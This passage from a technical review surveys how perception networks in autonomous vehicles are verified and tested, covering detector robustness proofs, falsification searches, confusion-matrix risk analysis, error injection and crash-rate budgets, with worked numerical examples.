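Elboher and colleagues add layers to the network that compute the left-hand side of the inequality, so the verifier only has to show that this value stays positive. To rule out a wrong label, it must also show that the right class keeps the highest score. They use α,β-CROWN, which first searches for a counterexample, then tries bounds that are quick to compute, and finally divides the problem into smaller cases. They report that this settles significantly more cases than methods based on interval bound propagation (IBP).

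One of their networks finds and labels German traffic signs in images of 64 by 64 pixels. It labeled 83.2% of the signs correctly, so it mislabeled about one in six even in unaltered images, and a robustness proof can't help with those errors.

The networks in both studies always output exactly one box, even when the image contains no object. A "miss" in these proofs is therefore a badly placed box, rather than a pedestrian the network scores below the confidence cut-off. Elboher and colleagues note that phantoms and misses become the same error in this setting. That makes the proofs a poor model of a road scene, where the two errors have different consequences.

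### Guarantees for larger detectors

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) proposes median smoothing, which runs the detector on many noisy copies of the image and reports the median of each box coordinate. If the total change to the image (the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes) is at most half the standard deviation of the noise, the new median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original noisy results. This works for a network of any size because the method does not use the network's weights. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector, and a vehicle using it would have to run the network many times for every frame.

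Liu and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and accept a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one. They run the detector on 30,000 noisy copies of an image to estimate the range of each output, then on another 5,000 to work out how much to widen those ranges. They then try to prove that at least one box, for all outputs within these ranges, has the right class, enough confidence and enough overlap with the object, and can't be discarded in favor of a badly fitting box. If the proof succeeds, they conclude with 98% confidence that at most 2% of random changes to the image could make the detector miss the object.

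Liu and colleagues tested YOLO networks on 100 everyday photographs containing more than 520 objects. With changes of up to two grey levels, the method certified 85% to 94% of the detections that had survived a million random changes. It is the only one of these methods that covers an ordinary detector from the image to the final list of boxes. But random noise rarely produces the worst case, and an image constructed by an attacker could fall within the remaining 2%. Liu and colleagues didn't use larger changes because the detectors became so fragile that a few samples were enough to find a failure.

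### How far the field is from a production detector

The yearly competition for these tools shows steady progress on general networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams entered, one withdrew, and α,β-CROWN won. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The heavy penalty makes sense because a false proof that no counterexample exists is hard to notice, whereas anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

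Little of this work has involved driving. *Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild* (Luo, Ma and Han, 2023) found hardly any verification benchmarks for driving, particularly for object detection. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of a verification toolbox that supports classifiers, image segmentation, video classification and graph neural networks, but it doesn't list object detectors. For networks too large for a proof, the toolbox offers a sampling method with a probabilistic guarantee, similar to that of Liu and colleagues.

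One of its new features accounts for changes in a network's weights. This matters for vehicles because their computers often store rounded weights, and a proof about the original weights doesn't automatically hold for the rounded ones. On a small digit classifier, with one layer's weights changed by as much as 8-bit rounding would change them, Tumlin and colleagues proved that 69 of 100 images kept the right label, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

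Luo and Liu's *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) is the recent work closest to detection. It verifies a network with about 657,000 parameters that locates 23 points on a parked aircraft. Other software then uses these points to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. The table compares the results so far.

| Work | Image size | Change to the image | Requirement | Share of cases proved |
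|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, digits | 90 × 90 | Noise of 0.1 grey levels | IoU of at least 0.5 | 67% |
| Cohen and colleagues, runways | 256 × 256 | Noise of 0.15 grey levels | IoU of at least 0.5 | 75% |
| Luo and Liu | 64 × 64 | One object pasted beside the aircraft | Orientation within 5°, position within 2 to 10 m depending on direction | 99% |
| Liu and colleagues | 640 × 640 | Random noise of up to 2 grey levels | Object stays in the list | 85% to 94%, with a probabilistic guarantee |

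The gap is larger than parameter counts suggest. The runway network has 16.9 million parameters, but 99% of them are in a single layer, based on the layer sizes that Cohen and colleagues give. It has only three convolutional layers (which scan an image for patterns), and Liu and colleagues report that existing formal tools for detectors can handle at most two or three. A YOLO input has 100 times as many pixel values as one of the traffic-sign images. None of these proofs covers a detector that combines cameras with radar and lidar.

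### Proving only what the brakes need

"No box changes" is much stricter than safe driving requires. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s and a car is standing in its lane 20 m ahead. The planner needs a detection of the obstacle and its approximate distance. The vehicle would still brake if the label changed from car to van, or if the box for a parked car far from the road disappeared. A requirement aimed at the hazard would be that, for every image in the set, the final list contains a box in the lane whose near edge is no more than about 22 m away.

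This is easier to prove. For a detector that outputs boxes as seen from above, the verifier can look for one candidate box that always stays in the lane, has enough confidence and has its near edge within 20 m. Each condition compares outputs with fixed numbers, so the verifier doesn't need IoU.

Suppression could still delete that candidate, but only in favour of a box whose IoU with it is at least 0.45. If the candidate is 4 m long and the boxes are aligned with the lane, the surviving box must cover at least 45% of the candidate's length, so its near edge can be at most 2.2 m further away. With the braking formula used earlier and a reaction time of 0.3 s, the planner would select a deceleration of 2.6 m/s² instead of 2.9 m/s², and it could correct the difference as the car came closer.

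This example is invented, but Luo and Liu's results suggest how much such a change can help. An earlier method checked each of the 23 points on the aircraft separately. Luo and Liu started from the position and orientation errors that the task allows and checked whether all the points together could exceed those limits. In the setting shown in the table, their method proved 99% of the cases and the earlier one proved none, with the same network and images. With limits five times stricter, their method proved only 10%, although 89% of the cases passed a test with 100 random images. So the method's bounds are still loose when the limits are strict.

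Some researchers limit the property to one type of error. *DetectorGuard* (2021) proves only that an attacker who hides an object by placing a printed patch in the scene will set off an alarm. The guarantee holds for every patch position and strategy within the assumed attack. Liu and colleagues' main property also covers only vanishing objects.

Such a property needs a counterpart for phantoms. *DetectorGuard* points out that a detector that reported every possible box would never miss anything. It would satisfy "no car in the lane vanishes", but the vehicle would never move. Engineers could therefore add a requirement for images of an empty lane, such as Topan and colleagues' rule that no phantom may cause braking harder than 3.5 m/s².

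Even the narrower property is stricter than necessary, because it forbids a miss in any single frame, although a tracker can bridge a short gap. A property such as "the detector never misses this car nine frames in a row" would be closer to Salay and colleagues' definition of a hazard, but the verifier would have to handle nine related images at once. NNV3 can already handle multiple frames at once for networks that label a whole video clip.

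### Fog, night and camera motion

The main objection to all this work is that a few grey levels of noise don't cause road crashes. In the Tempe crash, for example, the problem was that the software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg. Increasing ε doesn't answer this objection. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, argue that a set large enough to include the night-time version of an image also includes images that no camera could take. A bound over such a set therefore doesn't show how the network performs at night.

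A better approach is to describe the disturbance with a few numbers. When Cohen and colleagues changed the brightness of all pixels together, they could prove 67% of the runway cases for changes of up to two grey levels. With noise a tenth that size, they could prove only 28%. Two grey levels is still tiny compared with the change in brightness when a car drives into a tunnel.

Ghalan and colleagues work with much larger changes. In the driving simulator CARLA, they record the same view in clear weather and in fog, at night or in low sun, and then define every blend of the two images:

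x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The verifier now has one unknown instead of thousands, so it can cover the whole range from clear weather to full fog.

But blending a foggy image with a clear one doesn't quite reproduce thinner fog. If full fog lets through 50% of the light from an object 20 m away and 25% from one 40 m away, an equal blend raises these figures to 75% and 62.5%. Under the standard fog formula, real fog that lets through 75% at 20 m lets through only 56% at 40 m. The blend therefore shows distant objects too clearly, so a safety proof that relies on it could underestimate the effect of real fog.

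Looking realistic isn't enough either. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a fog formula that reproduced CARLA's images fairly well, but it affected the network far more strongly than the simulator's own fog did. They also left out rain because its random streaks don't fit between two fixed images.

Blending works even less well for movement. Luo and Liu's image sets contain blends of photographs with and without pasted people and vehicles, so they include half-transparent people but not the same person standing one metre to the left. Blending also fails to represent camera motion, because a blend of two viewpoints is a double exposure, not the view from a point between them. Luo and Liu mention work that models how a camera forms an image, which would let a verifier treat the camera's position as the unknown. They add that few studies of complete vision-based systems handle camera images directly.

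### Steering without an object list

Ghalan and colleagues' networks have no object list. They are end-to-end networks, which turn a camera image directly into a steering command, and the largest has 101,888 ReLUs. The car drives at a constant 32 km/h and must keep its centre within 0.67 m of the centre of the lane. If a steering error Δ lasts for a time T, the car drifts sideways by

y = v²T²Δ / (2L),

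where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. With T = 1.85 s, an error of 0.84° uses up the whole 0.67 m. At points along the route, the verifier bounds how far fog, darkness or low sun could move the steering away from its clear-weather value. Ghalan and colleagues certify the network if the average over the route stays within 0.84°.

For each of two simulated roads, Ghalan and colleagues trained one network on clear weather and another on all conditions, then compared the proofs with actual drives. On a highway, the two agreed in all six cases with a disturbance. This agreement is weaker evidence because they had chosen T by looking at when cars left the lane on that same highway, although they report that other values of T would have given the same verdicts. On a city road, with the same T, the proofs and drives agreed in four of six cases. In the other two, the network drove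 safely, but the verifier found combinations of fog or darkness, varying from point to point along the road, that pushed the average over the limit.

The average is the weak part of the method. On the city road, it covers 133 points about 1.6 s apart. An error of ten times the limit at one point would add only 8% of the limit to the average, but the car would drift 6.7 m if the error lasted 1.85 s. Ghalan and colleagues tried using the worst single point instead, but that test rejected networks that drove well. An average over a few seconds might work better.

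The city results also call for caution. The network trained on all conditions was certified against only one disturbance, low sun, where it drifted 0.67 m and used up its entire margin. The proof bounds only the change from clear-weather steering, and this network already drifted 0.40 m in clear weather.

The network trained only on clear weather left the lane in full-strength fog on every lap, although its average error at full strength was only 69% of the limit. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to its error at 41% strength, which slightly exceeds the limit. But the laps were in full-strength fog, so it seems more likely that the average missed a real failure. They haven't yet driven laps at intermediate strengths.

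A network that doesn't output an object list can't literally misclassify an object, because it never assigns a label. The car can still steer into a cyclist, however. The part of Salay and colleagues' definition that describes the driving situation and the dangerous behaviour still applies, but the part that lists sequences of perception errors does not. Engineers would have to replace that list with the sets of images that lead to a dangerous command.

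An advantage of this is that internal errors count only if they affect the steering. However, the comparison with clear weather can hide a serious error. If a network missed a pedestrian in both clear weather and fog, its steering wouldn't change, and the proof would succeed. Some end-to-end systems still produce an object list as an intermediate step, which engineers could check separately.

For the others, engineers would need a requirement on the command itself, such as "for every image with a car standing 20 m ahead in the lane, brake at 2.9 m/s² or more". The verifier can easily handle the braking threshold, but the requirement also needs a mathematical description of every image that shows such a car. Nobody can yet write one, just as nobody can fully specify "detect pedestrians".

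## Searching for errors that make the whole vehicle fail

A requirement on the whole vehicle, such as "never touch the car ahead", is easy to define and to check in a simulator, unlike "detect pedestrians". Engineers can therefore start from such a requirement and search for perception errors that make the vehicle violate it. They call this falsification because the aim is to find a counterexample rather than a proof. The search includes the planner and the brakes, unlike a robustness proof on the network alone, so engineers can set aside errors that don't affect the driving.

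### Two imaginary classifiers

The difficulty is the number of possible inputs. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, study an emergency braking system whose camera takes colour pictures of 1000 by 600 pixels. There are 256 to the power of 1.8 million such pictures. To avoid searching all of them, they first analyse the system without its neural network:

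1. They simulate the vehicle with a perfect classifier, from many starting speeds and distances. If it crashes here, the classifier can't be to blame.
2. They repeat the simulations with a classifier that is always wrong. If the vehicle still doesn't crash, they treat the classifier as irrelevant in that situation.
3. They keep the starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier but not with the always-wrong one. This is the region of uncertainty.
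4. They search for pictures that the real network gets wrong, using only pictures that fit the region.
5. They run the complete system with those pictures to see whether it crashes.

U⁺ is the set of starting conditions that meet the requirement with the perfect classifier, and U⁻ is the set that meets it with the always-wrong classifier. The region of uncertainty is U⁺ \ U⁻, the conditions in U⁺ that are not in U⁻.

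In a simplified, invented example, a vehicle approaches a stationary car 50 m ahead. The camera is responsible for detecting the car beyond 30 m, and radar takes over from there. The vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as either sensor detects the car. If the camera's classifier is perfect, the vehicle has 50 m to brake and can stop from 24.5 m/s. If the classifier is always wrong, the vehicle has 30 m and can stop from 19 m/s. Below 19 m/s, no classifier error can cause a crash, and above 24.5 m/s the vehicle crashes whatever the classifier reports, so engineers only have to search for misclassified pictures at speeds between the two.

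### The emergency-braking example

Dreossi and colleagues' system has the same division of work between radar and camera. The obstacle is a stationary car up to 60 m away, and the vehicle starts at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). They write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time:

G ¬(dist(t) ≤ 0),

where G means "at all times" and dist(t) is the distance to the car. Their search tool gives each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. For this requirement, it is the smallest distance reached during the run, in metres. The tool looks for inputs that push the value below zero.

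They also had to reduce the space of pictures. They placed a car on a photograph of a desert road and varied only its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They then sampled 1,000 combinations, spread evenly so that no part of the range went untested. The image network AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road and to recognise cars in either lane. This pointed to the pictures most likely to cause a crash:

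| Starting speed | Starting distance | Position of the car in the picture | Robustness (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Middle of the road | −24.6 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Middle of the road | −23.9 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Right | 9.1 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Middle of the road | −24.4 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Left | 12.4 |

The large negative values mean that the simulated vehicle drove through the obstacle and ended up more than 20 m beyond it. Moving the car to one side, where the network recognises it, prevented the crash.

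Other misclassifications in the region were harmless. At 25 mph from 45 m, for example, the vehicle stopped 7.7 m short. Dreossi and colleagues also found an isolated error in a second network, Inception-v3, which missed a car in one picture although it recognised the car in similar ones. This error couldn't affect the braking, because the picture corresponded to a car less than 5 m away, where the system relies on radar. A tester looking only at the network might still investigate it first.

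The braking controller may be as responsible for the crashes as the detection network. A vehicle travelling at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) can stop within 30 m by braking at only 2.1 m/s². If the radar did take over at 30 m, a better controller should have avoided the collision even though the camera had missed the car. Fixing the controller could therefore keep a whole group of detection errors from being hazardous without retraining the network.

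The always-wrong classifier isn't necessarily the worst case either. It is the worst case if detecting the obstacle can only make the vehicle brake earlier. But Uber's software in Tempe erased a pedestrian's tracking history whenever her label changed, so alternating between two labels could be worse than keeping a single wrong one. In a system like that, a situation could be safe with both imaginary classifiers and still lead to a crash with a real one. The method would leave that situation out of the region of uncertainty and never search it.

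### From confusion matrices to probabilities

A counterexample shows that a failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, calculate the probability that a vehicle meets its requirement from the detector's confusion matrix. In their example, a car must stop just before a crosswalk if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop otherwise. They write this in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as □ ("always") to ordinary logic. A simplified version of the first half is

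□(pedestrian → ¬(at crosswalk ∧ moving)).

At each time step the detector reports a label, and the controller chooses the next speed as if the label were right. The probability of going from state s₁ (a position and speed) to state s₂ is therefore

Pr(s₁, s₂) = Σ C(y, x), summed over every label y that makes the controller go from s₁ to s₂,

where x is what is really there and C(y, x) is the share of such objects that the detector labels y. Together these probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. A program called a model checker then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that meet the requirement.

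Detectors usually work better at short range, so a single matrix can be misleading. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, use a separate matrix for each range of distances. The following numbers for a pedestrian at a crosswalk are invented:

| Distance to the crosswalk | Reported as pedestrian | Reported as another object | Not reported |
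|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 20 m | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| 10 m | 98% | 1% | 1% |

Suppose a vehicle drives at 14 m/s (50 km/h). At each of the three distances, it brakes at 5 m/s² for the next 10 m if the detector reports a pedestrian, and otherwise keeps its speed. It needs 19.6 m of braking to stop, so the detector must report the pedestrian at least twice.

1. At 30 m, it starts braking with a probability of 0.70 and keeps its speed with a probability of 0.30.
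2. At 20 m, the probability of a second right label is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, and in that case the vehicle stops. The probability of exactly one right label so far is 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.34. The remaining 0.03 is the probability of none, and then it is too late to stop.
3. At 10 m, a vehicle with one right label gets its second with a probability of 0.98, which adds 0.34 × 0.98 = 0.333.

The vehicle has about a 3.7% probability of failing the requirement. Using the average detection rate of 86% at every distance would raise the calculated failure probability to 5.3%. Badithela and colleagues likewise found that matching the matrices to the distance and the planner made the analysis of a real detector less pessimistic.

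Speed affects the probability of failure far more than the choice of matrix does. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), the vehicle needs only 10 m to stop, so one correct label is enough. It fails only if all three labels are wrong, which has a probability of 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.06%. The same detector is about 60 times as likely to cause a failure at 50 km/h.

A wrong label can even help. In one of Badithela and colleagues' cases, the car starts at ten cells per time step, can lose only one cell per step, and has to slow down at every step to stop in time. The controller also slows down for other objects, so in the first nine steps either "pedestrian" or "other object" will do. Those two labels have a combined probability of 12/15. The last step requires "pedestrian", with a probability of 10/15. The car therefore stops with a probability of (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper gives 0.895, but its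 formula gives 0.0895.)

They also varied precision and recall. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but it came with lower precision, which made the car more likely to stop unnecessarily. Maximising either one could not satisfy all the requirements.

### Groups of people and linked errors

An ordinary confusion matrix counts every object, but a planner's decision often doesn't depend on detecting all of them. If three pedestrians are waiting at a crosswalk, the vehicle has to stop whether the detector reports one of them or all three. If the detector finds each pedestrian with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it finds all three only 51% of the time but at least one 99.2% of the time. Badithela and colleagues therefore propose a matrix labeled with statements about the scene, such as "there is a pedestrian" or "there is a pedestrian and an obstacle".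 They fill it in by counting frames instead of objects.

Counting frames also has the advantage of not assuming that misses within a group are independent. If all three people are standing in the dark, the detector may well miss them together, and the matrix will include that. But if the detector misses a child at the crosswalk and finds an adult at the same distance on the pavement, the frame still counts as correct, because "there is a pedestrian" is true.

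The method's most serious weakness is that it treats errors at different time steps as independent, although errors on the same object are often linked. If the errors in the crosswalk example were fully linked, the 10% of pedestrians the detector misses or mislabels at 20 m would all be among the 30% it gets wrong at 30 m, and those it gets wrong at 10 m would all be among that 10%. With the same confusion matrices, the failure probability would rise from 3.7% to 10% at 14 m/s. At 10 m/s, it would rise from 0.06% to 2%, more than 30 times as high.

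One remedy is to make the chance of a miss depend on whether the detector missed the object in the previous frame. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) does this with a Markov chain of two states, detected and missed. If a miss is followed by another miss 10% of the time, about one gap in 100 million lasts at least nine frames, long enough for the tracker in Salay and colleagues' example to drop the object. If a miss is followed by another 90% of the time, 43% of gaps last that long. Both detectors could have the same overall miss rate. Testers can measure the difference only on recordings of continuous drives, because single annotated pictures don't show which misses follow one another.

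Badithela and colleagues also assume that nothing else in the scene moves and that the car locates objects perfectly. They leave detections that match no annotated object out of the matrix because they consider such objects irrelevant to the evaluation. This excludes most phantom detections, so the method probably underestimates how often the vehicle stops for objects that aren't there.

### Inserting errors into the object list

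In error injection, also called fault injection, testers change the object list directly, without using images, and watch what the vehicle does. For example, *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes adding errors to recorded scenes from nuPlan. The errors include phantom objects, missed objects inside and outside the vehicle's path, wrong sizes, headings and velocities, and a wrong traffic-light colour.

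Inserting errors at random is inefficient because most of them have no effect. *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) presented DriveFI, an influential early alternative. DriveFI uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the variables in a system influence one another, to predict which faults would leave the vehicle too little room to stop, and then tests those faults. It found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. Many of these faults were corrupted values inside the computer rather than mistakes a detector would make, so the result mainly shows the value of a directed search.

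In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues at the self-driving company Five AI searched for sequences of errors that make a vehicle crash while keeping the detector's score as high as possible. They tested two planners in five driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator. The vehicle's tracker kept an object for one second without a detection.

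The first stage of the search hides one car at a time for a whole drive to find which cars lead to a crash when hidden. For each of these, it shortens the gap in detections until the gap is just long enough to cause the crash. The second stage restores random parts of the missing track, with small errors in position and heading, and keeps each change that raises the detection score and still causes a crash. The table gives the results of the search whose score had an extra penalty for long gaps.

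| Scenario | Misses after the first stage | Misses after the second stage | Correct detections after the second stage | Average position error | nuScenes detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 172 | 63 | 410 | 0.55 m | 0.78 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 | 35 | 674 | 0.05 m | 0.96 |
| Overtaking a parked car | 63 | 2 | 339 | 0.21 m | 0.94 |
| Right turn | 70 | 6 | 807 | 0.14 m | 0.96 |
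| Left turn | 48 | 1 | 383 | 0.12 m | 0.95 |

In the left turn, the vehicle crashed after a single miss among 384 detections, with position errors averaging 12 cm. Most of the error sequences scored better than the real detector BEVFusion did in 99% of the scenes the researchers tested it on. Sadeghi and colleagues noticed that the search often attacked the tracker by shifting a car's reported position a little further in each frame. At ten frames a second, a shift that grows by 10 cm per frame adds 1 m/s to the car's apparent speed, but it would barely change a metric that averages position errors.

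These results fit the earlier finding that detection scores correlate well with driving performance. A better detector can reduce crashes on average while a few particular sequences of tiny errors remain dangerous. So a high score can't rule those sequences out, even if the metric penalises long gaps in detection.

The simulation also made crashes somewhat easier to produce. To save time, the researchers replayed the other cars along fixed paths, so they couldn't brake to avoid the ego vehicle. The researchers report very little difference from a full simulation in these scenarios, where the vehicles don't interact much.

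### Whether a real detector would make the errors

An unrestricted search will find errors that no detector makes, such as missing a bus 5 m away in daylight. Sadeghi and colleagues checked for such unrealistic errors with a perception error model, a small network trained to imitate BEVFusion's misses and position errors on nuScenes. According to this model, the error sequences that caused crashes were more likely than at least 95% of the error sequences from real recordings.

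A dangerous sequence that is typical in every measured respect isn't necessarily common, because it is only one of an enormous number of typical sequences. When Sadeghi and colleagues added small random changes, many of the crashes disappeared while the detection scores stayed high, so the dangerous sequences seem to be isolated. Safety depends on the combined probability of all of them, which the researchers acknowledge they can't calculate.

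Their error model also treats objects separately and has no phantoms. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) train a more realistic model that considers the whole scene. It can imitate linked errors, such as similar wrong headings for a row of parked cars, and duplicate boxes along a camera's line of sight. For the camera detector DETR3D, it reproduced the relation between precision and recall about 27% more closely than the best simpler model.

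In the model, 32 random numbers determine each object's errors. Hanselmann and colleagues adjusted these numbers step by step to bring the planned path closer to another road user, but kept each number within κ standard deviations of its average. They ran the test on real nuScenes scenes, using a planner that had learned from human driving. The table shows the share of scenes in which the planner's three-second plan hit something.

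| Imitated detector | Real detections | Typical imitated errors | Search with κ = 1 | Search with κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 6.28% |

Hanselmann and colleagues describe this as an increase of up to 85%, which is the relative rise from 3.36% to 6.20%. The search turned fewer than 3 in 100 scenes from safe to unsafe, so the planner withstood most of the errors the search tried. With real detections, the plan already led to a collision in more than 3% of scenes, which suggests that the planner was fairly weak. Typical failures included sudden braking and setting off in stationary traffic.

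The errors that caused collisions were about as large as DETR3D's real errors, or smaller. This is good evidence that no single error was extreme, but weaker evidence that the combinations are realistic, because the limit applies to each random number separately. Hanselmann and colleagues discourage unlikely combinations with a penalty but don't forbid them.

The test also evaluated only the plan. The vehicle never drove, so it could not correct the plan when the next detections arrived. The errors it found are therefore candidates for hazardous misperceptions under Salay and colleagues' definition, rather than confirmed ones. A natural next step is to have the search choose errors over several seconds and run the planner in closed loop, as Sadeghi and colleagues did with their simpler error model.

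### Attacks that fool the detector but not the vehicle

Research on deliberate attacks also often tests the detector without the rest of the vehicle. Many researchers have shown that physical changes to an object can stop a detector from recognising it, and have measured success by the share of pictures in which the detector fails. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested well-known published attacks on stop-sign detection in a complete driving system, and none of them made the vehicle disobey the stop sign.

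This is plausible because a vehicle approaching a stop sign captures many images of it, at different sizes, and the tracker bridges short gaps in detection. An attack that succeeds in most of these images can still leave enough detections for the vehicle to stop, so the attack's success rate against the detector overstates the danger.

But the same researchers found that attacks designed with the whole vehicle in mind caused far more violations. So the earlier attacks failed partly because of how the attackers had designed and measured them, and a manufacturer can't rely on the rest of the system for protection. The useful measure for defenders is how often the vehicle breaks a driving rule over complete approaches at realistic speeds.

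### When the search finds nothing

All of these searches depend on a simulator or an error model, which can produce false failures or hide real ones. A network may miss a car in Dreossi and colleagues' composite pictures because the car looks pasted in, but recognise a real car in the same position. It may also recognise every simulated car but miss a real one behind a dirty windscreen. Changing the object list directly avoids unrealistic pictures, but the results then depend entirely on the error model. Sadeghi and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on recordings from real streets and used it in CARLA's simulated ones.

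A counterexample is still useful because engineers can look for the same kind of error in recordings or recreate the scene on a test track. If the real detector never makes the error, they have lost some time.

A search that finds no crashes is much harder to interpret. Before their directed search, Sadeghi and colleagues adjusted the vehicle's settings until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical errors in each of five scenarios. The directed search then found crashes in all five. Even if 1 in 1,000 typical error sequences caused a crash, 100 random samples would miss the problem 90% of the time. A directed search does better, but it covers only the kinds of error its designers included. This one included no phantom objects, so it could not have found dangerous braking on a clear road.

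Dreossi and colleagues don't expect to prove a realistic system correct, and their search stops when it finds a crash or runs out of computing time. But they describe how the method could become a proof. Engineers would have to prove, rather than simulate, what happens with the perfect classifier and the always-wrong one, and then show that the real network makes no dangerous error anywhere in the region of uncertainty. The second step has the same specification problem as proofs about end-to-end networks.

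## From an acceptable crash rate to an allowed error rate

Engineers start with an acceptable crash rate for the vehicle, then calculate how often the detector may make each kind of error that can cause a crash. The calculation is short, but believable numbers for it are hard to find because some of the events are too rare to measure.

### A target for the vehicle

The usual starting point is the crash rate of human drivers. Oboril and colleagues use German motorway statistics for 2019, which list 19,980 crashes with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion km. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one such crash in about 130,000 hours of driving. They suggest that an autonomous vehicle should be 10 to 100 times better, which means one such crash in 1 to 10 million hours.

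The next step is to multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the traffic situation is dangerous at that moment. In drone recordings of German motorways, about 20% of the driving time counted as dangerous because the car ahead was braking or a collision was less than five seconds away. One severe miss in five would therefore cause a crash. If the vehicle is allowed one crash in a million hours, the detector is allowed five severe misses in the same time.

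As an illustration, Oboril and colleagues ran the lidar detector PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings from Lyft and found three severe misses, totaling 17 frames. They counted every frame as a separate error, which gives 12 errors an hour and a crash about every 25 minutes. Counting three misses instead gives a crash every 2.3 hours, though with so few events the 95% confidence interval is about 0.8 to 11 hours. They point out that a real vehicle would have more sensors and a better detector. They also concede that one miss lasting 500 frames is very different from 100 misses of five frames each, although their method treats the two alike.

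### Splitting the crash probability

Salay and colleagues can tell those two cases apart, because their hazardous misperception patterns pair a driving situation S with the sequences of errors M that are dangerous in it. They start from the probability that a randomly chosen moment of driving is a crash caused by misperception, with one moment per frame, and split it in four steps:

1. They sort the crashes by pattern. If no two patterns overlap, the probabilities simply add up. Crashes that fit no pattern go into a remainder R.
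2. For each pattern i, they apply the chain rule of probability, which turns the probability that several things happen together into a product. This gives P(crash) = Σ P(crash | Sᵢ, Mᵢ) · P(Mᵢ | Sᵢ) · P(Sᵢ) + R.
3. They divide the middle term by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain or glare: P(Mᵢ | Sᵢ) = Σ P(Mᵢ | Sᵢ, Cⱼ) · P(Cⱼ | Sᵢ), summed over every condition Cⱼ.
4. They use a "linking expression" to calculate the probability of a whole sequence of errors from the error rate in single frames, which testers can measure.

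The three factors in the second step are the probability of a crash given the errors, the probability of the errors given the situation, and the exposure to the situation. Engineers can estimate the probability of a crash by inserting errors into simulated drives. They can estimate exposure from traffic data and get the frequency of rain from weather services. Only the error rates in single frames depend directly on the detector, so after retraining it, engineers can usually remeasure those rates and keep the rest of the argument.

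Engineers can also use the formula to set a risk budget. If the vehicle may have ten perception-caused crashes in ten million hours, they might allow three for stopped cars and two for left turns, and divide the other five among the remaining situations. A detector that exceeds its share in one situation can make up for it by staying below its share in another.

The remainder is the weakest term. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on an NHTSA list of scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6%. But those crashes involved human drivers, and a detector can make errors that people rarely make, such as failing to see a large trailer in daylight. The share of crashes it causes that fit no listed scenario could therefore be much larger.

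The fourth step also produces a new score, the risk-aware performance metric. Testers select only frames that fit a given situation and condition, and measure how often the detector makes the one error that matters there. (The published formula counts the frames without the error, but the worked example uses the share with it.) In the stopped-car case below, the metric counts only failures to detect the car directly ahead, not phantoms or missed pedestrians. Engineers can use this metric, unlike the criticality weights discussed earlier, to calculate a crash probability and compare it with a target.

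### The stopped car ahead

In the worked example, the ego vehicle drives at up to 11.1 m/s (40 km/h) in a small city and approaches a stopped car. PointPillars processes ten lidar frames a second. The vehicle normally brakes at 2.01 m/s² and can brake at up to 2.86 m/s².

At full speed, the vehicle starts braking 34.7 m from the stopped car and should stop 4 m short of it. When 19.65 m remain, it has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. In the worst case that Salay and colleagues found, the tracker loses the stopped car at this point and the vehicle accelerates at 3.02 m/s². After 0.48 s, it is moving at 9.4 m/s with 15.5 m left, and stopping takes nearly all its braking capacity, so any longer loss of tracking ends in a crash.

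An interruption of 0.48 s corresponds to five frames. The tracker drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row, so the detector has to miss the car at least 9 + 5 = 14 times. An approach lasts up to 55 frames. If each frame has the same miss probability p, and the misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more is

P(M | S) ≤ Σ C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55,

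where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

To estimate p, Salay and colleagues took frames from KITTI with a car directly ahead. They separated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 m, because they expected more misses there. They then added a margin for sampling error to each measured rate, using a 99% confidence interval:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
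|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
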